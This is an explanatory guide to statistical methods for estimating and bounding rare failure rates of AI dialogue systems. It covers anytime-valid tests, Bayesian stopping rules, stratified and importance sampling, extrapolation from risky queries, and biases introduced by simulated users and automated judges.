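*Anytime-valid* methods keep their error guarantee no matter how often testers check the results or why they stop. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains these methods as bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can reliably make money, so a large profit is evidence against it.

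Suppose a tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the system fails 1% of the time. A clean dialogue multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99 = 1.0091, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is

0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the system fails more often than 1% of the time, the tester loses money on average.

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, players who stopped on reaching $20 would average more than $1, and the game would not be fair. A tester who reaches $20 can therefore reject a failure rate of 1% or more with at most a 5% chance of error, even if they check the balance after every dialogue. If no dialogue fails, reaching $20 takes 332 dialogues.

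The money in this example is an *e-process*. An e-process starts at 1, never becomes negative, and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester stops. The bet uses the same ratio as Wald's test. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the two tests are equivalent if Wald's has no boundary for accepting the hypothesis. Because the bet has no such boundary, a tester who runs out of money or patience has not shown that the system fails 1% of the time.

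The tester can also make a bolder bet that the system never fails. This bet multiplies the money by 1/0.99 after each clean dialogue, so it reaches $20 after 299 dialogues, the same number that the zero-failure bound requires for a rate of 1%. However, a single failure loses all the money. The more cautious bet takes 33 more clean dialogues to reach $20, but it leaves the tester with some money after a failure.

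### Confidence sequences and what they save

To estimate a failure rate instead of testing one value, testers can bet against every possible rate at once. After each dialogue, the 95% interval consists of the rates against which no bet has reached $20. These intervals form a *confidence sequence*, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is guaranteed to have that chance of containing the true rate only at a sample size chosen in advance, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

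Because of this protection, the intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones at the same sample size. In the simulation by Patra and Jha, an e-value method kept false alarms to 2.2% over 100 looks, well below its limit of 5%. A method that stays further below its limit tends to miss more real differences.

*CELEUS* (2026) recovers some of the lost precision. It uses a small language model to help predict how the tested model will do on each item in a large pool. It then selects items where the prediction is likely to be wrong, checks them, and corrects the estimate for the unequal chances of selection. On three benchmarks, it needed a median of 3,156 to 5,840 checked items to get an interval 5 percentage points wide. That was 54% to 62% fewer than a standard e-process method, which needed 6,889 to 15,336.

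But testers who can commit to a sample size need even fewer labels. An ordinary interval of the same width takes at most about 1,540 randomly chosen items, around half the smallest number for *CELEUS*. The method also reduces only the number of labels, not replies, because it first runs the tested model on the whole pool. For dialogues, it could reduce the cost of expert judges but not the number of conversations to generate. The three benchmarks were single-turn classification and multiple-choice tests with 68,000 to 128,000 items each.

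Hsu and Shekhar found that uniform random sampling of items sometimes gave narrower intervals than more adaptive rules. Adaptive rules can also make the interval miss the true value more often than the stated error rate allows. *CELEUS* tested an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which uses the same data to group the items and to calculate the interval. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of 5%.

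Testers who may stop early also need to control the mix of scenarios. If they run all the refunds before the bookings and stop early, they may get a failure rate only for refunds. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) recommends drawing scenarios in the proportions of the target population and using one confidence sequence for all of them, if the overall rate is the only goal. In Hait's simplified calculation, a separate guarantee for each of ten equally common categories requires at least about ten times as many observations.

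Sometimes testers look for weak spots by choosing each case based on earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use e-processes to test whether a system's accuracy falls below a required level on any sufficiently large group of inputs. They sometimes reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. But samples chosen this way contain too many difficult cases to estimate the average failure rate, and a system may pass only because the tester was poor at finding its weak spots. The weak spots in their experiments each covered at least 5% of inputs, so 20 observations would not be enough to detect failures that occur once in thousands of dialogues.

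### Stopping when the estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a Bayesian program from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly updates a credible interval during a test and stops when the interval is narrow enough. The program has an item threshold, which determines when a single question needs no more repeats, and a group threshold, which determines when the average for a whole task is precise enough to end that part of the test. By default, the program uses 97% intervals. With a threshold of 0.05, it stops when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. A fallback rule ends the test if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

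Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items repeated ten times, for about 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. For pass-or-fail scores, it would have removed 59% to 84% of the trials.

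Much of this saving comes from how large the original plan was. When Pilditch drew random samples the same size as the shortened tests, the samples' average pass-or-fail scores were within 1.7 points of the full result. A team that already knew the precision it needed could have planned a smaller test. optstop is more useful when the team does not know in advance how variable the results will be.

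A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In a separate simulation, optstop's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Anyone who uses it to decide when to stop should therefore be cautious about reporting its interval as the final uncertainty.

### Adapting optstop to rare failures

optstop is more cautious when the success rate is very low. If the estimated rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the threshold, so the interval must be less than 1 point wide instead of 5. This gives the model more chances to show a rare ability. None of the nine settings used this rule, because the lowest success rate was about 5%.

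Pilditch tested the rule separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the program stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But this experiment applied the extra caution to estimates below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so the default might not have prevented the early stop at 2.7%.

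The caution covers low success rates, so a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time never triggers the rule. Pilditch calls rare failures "less decision-relevant" when the aim is to measure how well a model does something it clearly can do, but they matter most in a failure test. In a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, the 97% interval for the failure rate is already less than 5 percentage points wide after 68 dialogues without a failure, but a test of this size has an even chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100 dialogues.

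Testers can reverse the scale by recording a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The extra caution then applies when failures are rare, and by the same simple calculation they need 348 clean dialogues. This is still far too few for a limit of one failure in 1,000. The threshold should depend on the highest acceptable failure rate, and a test should end in approval only when the interval's upper limit is below that rate. For a limit of one in 1,000, this takes about 3,500 clean dialogues at 97% probability.

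Testers should switch off the fallback rule or make it much stricter, because an interval that has stopped shrinking may still include unacceptable rates. For numerical reasons, optstop's statistical model also keeps every item's estimated success rate between 0.25% and 99.75%. With the scale reversed, its estimate of the average failure rate can never fall below 0.25%, however many dialogues pass without a failure. Testers whose limit is lower than that need to change this setting in the code or use another method.

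### Whether the stopping rule matters

Suppose two teams each run 100 dialogues and see one failure, in the last dialogue. The first team had planned to run 100 dialogues, while the second had planned to stop at the first failure. A frequentist, who judges a method by how often it would err in repeated studies, calculates different 95% upper bounds on the failure rate for the two teams. The first team's bound is 4.7%. The second team's is 3.0%, because a system with a higher failure rate would rarely have reached the 100th dialogue without failing.

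A Bayesian analysis gives both teams the same answer, which is 4.6% with a uniform prior, because the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the results, which are identical here. Pilditch cites this *stopping rule principle* as a main reason for using Bayesian methods in optstop.

Frequentists object that a team can stop at a favourable moment. Suppose testers with a uniform prior approve a system as soon as they are 95% sure that its failure rate is below 1%. They can approve it after 298 dialogues without a failure, 472 with one failure or 627 with two. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5.0% chance of approval at the first of these points, but a 9.4% chance across all three. Continuing past 627 dialogues would raise the chance further.

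Bayesians can reply that this calculation covers only systems with a failure rate of 1%. If the prior correctly describes the systems that testers meet, at least 95% of the systems they approve will have a rate below 1%, no matter when they stop testing. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to count errors among systems with a 1% failure rate or among approved systems.

In *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) distinguish three things people mean when they say Bayesian methods can handle flexible stopping: the stopping rule does not change the result, the stated probabilities remain accurate on average given the prior, and the false-alarm rate stays below a fixed limit. They prove that all three hold under certain conditions, but conclude that practical performance depends on the model, the prior and the goal.

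The prior is the weak point in practice, because testers often use a default that nobody believes exactly. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) concludes that flexible stopping is usually a problem for people who use default priors. A company that has to limit the chance of approving a bad system should therefore use a fixed sample size, planned looks or an anytime-valid method. If it uses a Bayesian rule, it can simulate the whole procedure with systems that are slightly too bad to approve and count how many pass.

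### What to fix in advance and what to report

A test plan should be specific enough that two people following it would run the same test. The testers should save a dated copy before running the first dialogue.

| | Fix before the test | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model, instructions, tools, simulated user and judge | Exact versions and any changes during the test |
| Settings | Temperature, turn limit and time limit | All settings, including defaults |
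| Scenarios | Population, mix and method of selection | Number of scenarios and number with a failure |
| Runs | Runs per scenario and rules for retries | All runs started, finished and judged |
| Exclusions | Valid reasons for removing a dialogue | Number removed for each reason |
| Crashed dialogues | Which crashes count as failures and which allow a rerun | Number of each kind, and the failure rate if all count as failures |
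| Interval method | Formula, confidence level and treatment of repeated runs | The interval with its method and level |
| Stopping rule | Condition, number of looks and maximum size | When and why the test stopped |

Crashed dialogues need their own rule because crashes are often related to failures. A system that is failing a task may call the same tool repeatedly until it reaches the time limit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 dialogues crash and 10 of the other 980 fail. Leaving out the crashes gives a failure rate of 1.0%, but if the system caused all the crashes, the rate is 3.0%. Testers should rerun a crashed dialogue only if the cause was outside the system, such as a power cut in their office.

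Published results often omit the method used to calculate intervals. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that many AI companies draw error bars of one standard error on each side, often without a label. Readers tend to assume that these bars almost certainly contain the true value, but they do so only about 68% of the time. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals. Only 16% of 445 papers about benchmarks included any statistical test.

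Testers may have good reason to change a plan, for example if they find that the judge misreads a criterion. They should then record the change and its date and, if they can, give the results under both the old and new rules.

A complete result for a shop might look like this. The testers drew 3,000 scenarios at random from October's requests and ran each once, at the model's default temperature and with a limit of 30 turns. Twelve runs ended when the testers' network failed, and the testers repeated each of these once, as the plan allowed. Five of the 3,000 completed dialogues failed, two by reaching the turn limit. The failure rate was 0.17%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.39%. If the twelve interrupted runs also count as failures, the rate is 0.57%. The testers looked at the results only once, after the last dialogue.

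## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary sampling

A test of 3,000 dialogues can support a claim about failures that occur once in a few hundred dialogues. Showing that a model meets the target in the earlier company budget, one legal dispute in 250,000 dialogues, would take about 750,000 randomly chosen dialogues without a failure. Testers can get more information from each dialogue if they choose ones that are likely to fail, or measure how close the successful ones came to failing. They then have to use those results to estimate the failure rate that customers would experience.

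### Finding failures is not measuring their rate

Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, tested an assistant that plans routes and controls car settings, using six language models. In the unguided test, a simulated driver simply pursued a goal. In the guided test, another component chose from five strategies for the driver, such as asking for a trip with several stops and little time, each aimed at one kind of failure. Once a kind of failure had occurred, the component dropped the strategy aimed at it and tried the others.

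The judge failed 19.2% of 5,655 unguided conversations and 82.7% of 2,895 guided ones. The guided test gave developers many more failures to repair. It produced 2,394 distinct failing conversations, while the unguided test produced 1,084 from almost twice as many conversations. Poor planning appeared in 62.3% of guided conversations and only 0.6% of unguided ones.

The strategies may not explain the whole difference, because the guided test also used different driver personalities and sometimes allowed ten turns instead of eight. When the researchers grouped the failing conversations by similarity, both tests had failures in nearly all the groups, so guidance mainly produced more examples of the same kinds of failure.

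The failure rate for real drivers depends on the mix of conversations they have, so neither percentage measures it. To estimate that rate from a guided test, testers need to know how much more often the test creates each situation than real use does. Negi and colleagues' strategies make this very hard to calculate because they react to what has already happened in the conversation.

The best test for finding failures may be poor for estimating the failure rate, and vice versa. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of language models for code, therefore assesses sampling methods for both purposes.

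### Stratified sampling

In *stratified sampling*, testers divide the population into groups, called strata, and choose how many dialogues to run from each. They then weight each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic:

overall failure rate = Σ W_h × p_h

where W_h is the share of traffic in group h and p_h is the failure rate in that group.

Suppose 2% of a shop's dialogues are risky because the customer disputes a charge. The testers run 1,000 of these and 30 fail, which gives a failure rate of 3% for this group, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. A random sample of 2,000 dialogues would include only about 40 risky ones, so the standard error would be 2.7 points.

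The testers also run 1,000 dialogues from the other 98% of traffic, and none fails. The estimate of the overall failure rate is 0.02 × 3% = 0.06%, but the zero-failure bound for the ordinary dialogues is still about 0.3%. To get a 95% upper limit on the overall rate, the testers can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each group, which raises the ordinary group's bound slightly.

| | Risky dialogues | Ordinary dialogues |
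|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 2% | 98% |
| Failures in 1,000 dialogues | 30 | 0 |
| Upper limit on the group's rate | 4.3% | 0.37% |
| Most it can add to the overall rate | 0.09% | 0.36% |

The overall rate could therefore be as high as 0.45%. Most of that figure comes from uncertainty about the ordinary dialogues, none of which failed, so running additional risky dialogues would hardly lower it. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the testers would need roughly 24,000 ordinary dialogues without a failure.

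A random sample of 2,000 dialogues would probably have given a tighter upper limit on the overall failure rate. If one dialogue failed, close to the expected number, the 95% upper limit would be 0.24%. Heavy testing of the risky group is worthwhile if the shop wants to know how it treats those customers, or has good reason to believe the other dialogues are safe.

To estimate the overall failure rate, testers should often draw fewer dialogues from the risky group than they might expect. The standard error is smallest when the number of dialogues in each group is proportional to W_h × sqrt(p_h(1 − p_h)), where W_h is the group's share of all dialogues in use and p_h is its failure rate. If risky dialogues make up 2% of use and fail 3% of the time, while ordinary ones fail once in 10,000, about three quarters of the test dialogues should be ordinary.

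Each group's share of traffic also has to be right. If disputes made up 4% of traffic instead of 2%, they would add 0.12 percentage points to the overall rate instead of 0.06. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that the benefit depends on how well the groups separate likely failures from unlikely ones. Testers have to define the groups before they know which dialogues will fail.

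### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* works with individual probabilities instead of groups. Testers draw scenarios from a distribution q that favours likely failures, and weight each result by how common the scenario is in real use:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here n is the number of dialogues, x_i is the scenario of dialogue i, and f(x_i) is 1 if the dialogue failed and 0 otherwise. The probability of drawing that scenario is p(x_i) in real use and q(x_i) in the test.

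In the shop's test, half of the dialogues were risky, compared with 2% in real use, so each risky failure has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. An ordinary failure would have a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. The 30 risky failures give an estimated failure rate of 30 × 0.04 / 2,000 = 0.06%, as before. A single ordinary failure would add 0.098 percentage points and more than double the estimate.

The ideal q would draw each scenario in proportion to p(x) times its probability of failing, but constructing it requires already knowing where the failures are. A poor guess at q can be worse than ordinary sampling. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. If q almost never draws a scenario that fails in real use, most tests will miss the failure, and the rare test that includes it will give a huge estimate.

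Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends drawing some of the sample from the original distribution, p. If 10% of the draws come from p and the rest from q, no weight can exceed 10. The test still provides little evidence about unexpected failures. Suppose testers run 10,000 dialogues this way, and q never draws a certain kind of scenario. Only the roughly 1,000 dialogues drawn from p could reveal a failure of that kind, so if testers see none, its rate could still be about 0.3%.

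Testers can also apply importance sampling to the model's output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws replies from a modified, less safe version of the model and weights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from much larger ordinary samples.

In a dialogue test, the simplest approach is to apply the weights only to the choice of scenario and leave the simulated user and the system unchanged. The testers then need to know only how common each type of scenario is. If they make the simulated user more aggressive, they also need to know how likely a real customer is to write the same messages.

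*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that importance sampling can be dangerous when failures are severe, because it deliberately causes many of them. A system that can issue real refunds should therefore run on a copy of the database during such a test.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from queries that did not fail in the test but could have. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually pass a single run, yet it is much riskier than one that does so once in a billion. Their method has five steps:

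1. Draw a few hundred queries from the population expected in use.
2. Estimate the probability p that each query produces the behaviour.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b) / a, and convert this score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

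(The paper has the wrong sign for b in step 5.) The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow the Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of S is then nearly linear at high scores.

Suppose the riskiest of 900 queries has a failure probability of 0.1%, the tenth-riskiest has 0.01%, and the eight queries ranked between them lie on the line joining these two. The line has a = −8.0 and b = −22.3.

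| Number of queries | Expected probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.01% |
| 900 | 0.1% |
| 9,000 | 0.56% |
| 90,000 | 2.1% |

The riskiest of 90,000 queries would be expected to produce the behaviour about once in 49 attempts, although no query in the test did so more than once in 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the misses could be very large.

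The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make an unsafe system seem safe enough to release. A company should therefore not use the forecast as an upper limit.

The line depends on only ten queries, so a different sample could change it considerably. The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or adapt to the model's defences.

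In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular sentence or keyword directly from the model's token probabilities, which avoided repeated runs. A dialogue can fail in many different ways over many turns, so testers would have to estimate each scenario's failure probability from repeated runs. Running each of 900 scenarios 1,000 times would take 900,000 dialogues, ten times the 90,000 covered by the forecast.

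Fewer answers would be needed if the riskiest scenarios failed more often. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 answers for each query and checked each answer for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. They also suggest that testers stop running queries that are clearly not among the ten riskiest.

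### Learning where failures concentrate

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses importance sampling and learns the distribution q from the failures it finds. It tested three small models on school arithmetic problems generated by a program that fills names and numbers into templates. Each template had about 100,000 versions, and failures were often concentrated in a few of them. In one template, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

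The *cross-entropy method* finds such values automatically:

1. Start by drawing every value of every parameter with its original probability.
2. Run a batch of problems and collect the failures.
3. For each parameter, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, using the importance weights to correct for the way the problems were drawn.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares.
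5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times in all.
6. Mix in some draws from the original distribution, as Hesterberg recommends, and use the importance-sampling formula to estimate the failure rate.

Suppose a parameter has 20 equally likely values, and one of them accounts for 82% of failures. The probability that the test samples this value starts at 5%, rises to 12.7% after the first round and reaches about 55% after ten. The test then contains many more failures, and the weights correct the estimated failure rate for this.

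In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than ordinary sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. Across the paper's 52 comparisons with a 10% share of original draws, the median reduction was slightly less than threefold, and in 18 of them it was less than twofold. The researchers chose the best batch size for each comparison after seeing the results, so a tester who has to choose it in advance may get a smaller reduction.

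The largest saving also depended on how the researchers defined a failure. Taking the majority of several answers to each problem removes most occasional errors and leaves the consistent ones. On the same template, the saving was 156-fold with a majority of 16 answers but only 1.06-fold with a majority of four. Customers get one answer, so their failures include the occasional errors, which are harder to predict.

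The method also needs some failures to update its sampling probabilities. If a system fails once in 100,000 dialogues, there is a 90% chance that ten rounds of 1,000 dialogues will contain no failures.

This method needs only the model's answers, so it works with hosted models. Each scenario must be made up of parameters whose probabilities in real use are known. For a shop, the parameters could be the product, the reason for the return, the payment method and the customer's mood. If the system failed mainly when a customer returned a gift without a receipt, the method could learn to draw more such scenarios. But it varies each parameter independently, so it would save less sampling if only particular combinations caused failures.

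### Following the most promising partial outputs

The third method looks for signs of failure while the model is still writing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it from simulations of molecules. It spends more of the budget on partial replies that seem likely to become failures, without changing the model:

1. Start many replies to the same prompt and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
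2. Let the model extend each reply by a fixed number of tokens.
3. Group the partial replies by how likely they seem to lead to the rare behaviour.
4. Give each group the same number of places. Fill them with copies of replies from that group, chosen at random in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, without copying any after the last extension. The estimated probability is the total weight of the replies that show the behaviour.

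Suppose 2 of 100 partial replies look dangerous. The dangerous-looking group has a total weight of 0.02, and the harmless-looking group has 0.98. If each group gets 50 copies, each dangerous-looking copy has a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004, and each harmless-looking copy has a weight of 0.0196. If five of the dangerous-looking copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

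The estimate is correct on average however the testers form the groups, but bad groups make it less precise. Liu and colleagues show this with a small story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. They ran each version of the method 40 times. The best version grouped partial stories by the model's *activations* (the numbers it calculates internally) at first and by a toxicity score later. Ordinary sampling would need 2.2 times as many stories to be as precise. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was worse still.

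Individual estimates from even the best version were unreliable. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, close to the true value, but their standard deviation was 2.00 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling of the same size would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five repeats. The results below are for the version that uses activations. The last column shows the calculated standard error for ordinary sampling with the same number of replies.

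| Category of request | Reference rate | Spread of estimates | Expected spread with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

The method seems to help only with the rarest of the three behaviours, though five repeats give only a rough measure of the spread. Liu and colleagues emphasise its comparisons with two methods that draw from a modified distribution, and it was more accurate than both.

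Weighted ensemble sampling also lets testers change the criterion after sampling. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and reused the same samples, the versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used activations had errors of 1% to 2%. The two methods that draw from a modified distribution had errors of about 60%, because they had concentrated their sampling on the original definition.

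In a dialogue, testers could pause after each turn instead of after a fixed number of tokens, then copy the dialogues in which the customer is growing frustrated or the system has misread the order. This would not require activations, but testers would have to copy the database and the simulated user's state along with the text, and a judge would have to score every unfinished dialogue. The method would help little with failures that come without warning, such as a wrong refund in an otherwise normal dialogue.

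### What the three methods require

None of the three papers tested its method on complete dialogues.

| | Extrapolation | Learned sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Token probabilities, or many answers per query | Answers only | Ability to continue partial replies, and activations for the best results |
| Main assumption | Queries in use resemble those in the test, and the highest scores follow a line | Failures concentrate on a few values of known parameters | Partial replies show signs of the coming failure |
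| Tested on | Single requests and multiple-choice questions | Arithmetic problems, with majority votes | Single replies to fixed prompts |
| Result | Forecast of the riskiest query, or of the chance of any failure | Failure rate across a template | Failure rate for one prompt |

Learned sampling is the easiest method to adopt for a dialogue test, because testers can already choose their scenarios and need no special access. They should first try it on a failure common enough to measure by ordinary sampling and check that the two estimates agree.

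### How researchers score the estimates

To compare methods, researchers need cases in which they know the true probability. For *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran very small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose single-token outputs (roughly, single words) with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation from the models' activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

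The usual squared error is a poor score for such small numbers. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only one in a trillion. Wu and Hilton instead used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment used the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

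*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposed a loss that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets testers decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The best method on the same small models depended on this choice. When both errors counted about equally, the paper's own method won on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, an older method did better because its estimates were usually too high. The importance-sampling methods often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned zero.

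Before choosing a method, a company should decide whether it would be worse to overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. A method that usually overestimates may be preferable for a failure that could kill someone, but it could needlessly delay a release over a minor one.

### What rigorous bounds offer

A low estimate from any of these methods does not guarantee that the true probability is low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, for a given prompt and judge. A program explores the possible replies token by token, favouring those that seem likely to become harmful. Whenever it finds a harmful reply, it adds the exact probability that the model would write it to a running total. Unexplored replies can only increase this total, so the true probability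 is at least as high.

The program needs token probabilities and activations, and it works on one prompt at a time. In one experiment with a three-billion-parameter model at temperature 1, it used 1,000 tokens to find a lower bound of about one in 2.4 million on the rate of harmful replies. An ordinary sample of the same size contained no harmful replies and gave a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 5.2%, or about one in 19. The true rate could be anywhere between these two bounds. The lower bound varied widely. It reached about one in 750,000 with another prompt and was zero in some settings.

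If the lower bound on a prompt's failure rate is above the highest rate a company can accept for that prompt, the company can reject the system without running more tests. A lower bound below that rate shows only that the failure is possible, so the company still needs an upper bound from ordinary sampling before it can approve the system.

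## Errors of simulated users and judges that more dialogues do not remove

Simulated users and automated judges make it practical to test a model on thousands of dialogues. But if the simulated users are easier to serve than real customers, or the judge misreads a criterion, the same error affects every dialogue. Adding dialogues then makes the estimated failure rate more precise but does not remove the error.

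### Random and systematic error

*Random error* comes from chance in which scenarios the testers draw and in how each run goes, and it shrinks as they add dialogues. *Systematic error*, or bias, is the difference between the true failure rate and the rate the test would show after an unlimited number of dialogues.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured a gap of this kind on *τ-bench*, the test that includes Mei's returns. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and ran the same tasks with 31 language models as simulated users. The system under test failed 36.4% of the time with people, but only 22.2% with the most favourable simulator.

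If the rate with people is right, a test with that simulator has a bias of 14.2 percentage points. Its typical total error is

total error = sqrt(bias² + standard error²)

| Dialogues | Standard error | Total error | 95% interval around 22.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 points | 15.4 points | 11% to 34% |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 14.3 points | 19% to 26% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 14.2 points | 21% to 23% |

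The interval from 50 dialogues comes close to 36.4%, but the one from 5,000 dialogues is far from it, even though it looks much more trustworthy.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated customers write more than people and are more polite. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, did so in 1.0%. People used polite phrases in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%. When a customer had to return an air purifier in one task, the system asked for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three.

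Simulated users can also make a system fail more often than it does with people. This happened with four models trained specially to imitate users, and Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. Better instructions may not solve the problem either. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks, it became less polite, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

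The 36.4% figure only approximates the rate for real customers, because the participants lived in the United States and only pretended to have a problem, and a language model screened out conversations it considered badly acted.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how often the system succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. Its success rate with US participants differed from the simulated rate by an average of 15.1 points across the levels. The system succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

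Part of the first gap is probably luck. A task can fail five times in a row by chance, and some of these tasks would have succeeded in new simulated runs too. Luck is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. The average for all the shop tasks was about 68%, so new simulated runs would be more likely to raise the 60% than lower it. But both figures are rough, because each level had only three tasks.

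The gap also depended on who the customers were. The system succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Testing with a single simulated user would not have shown this difference.

Dialogues with simulated users can fail for different reasons than dialogues with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and held the system alone responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. Developers who fixed only the problems they saw in simulation would miss many that begin with a confused or incomplete request. The simulated user was at fault in another 40.0% of the simulated failures, so the test plan should state in advance how to count such dialogues.

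### Evidence in favour of simulated users

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models, about half on mathematics tutoring and half on writing documents. They compared people's ratings of the models with ratings based on simulated conversations. With basic simulators, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when each simulator had a profile of a particular person, with details such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, and one with a person cost $5.33 to $6.50.

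These results support using simulators to rank systems, but not to estimate a failure rate. If a simulator overstated every system's score by the same 14 points, the correlation would still be perfect. The profiles also came from the same human conversations that the simulators had to reproduce. A company testing a new system has no such conversations yet, although it could build profiles from older customer chats.

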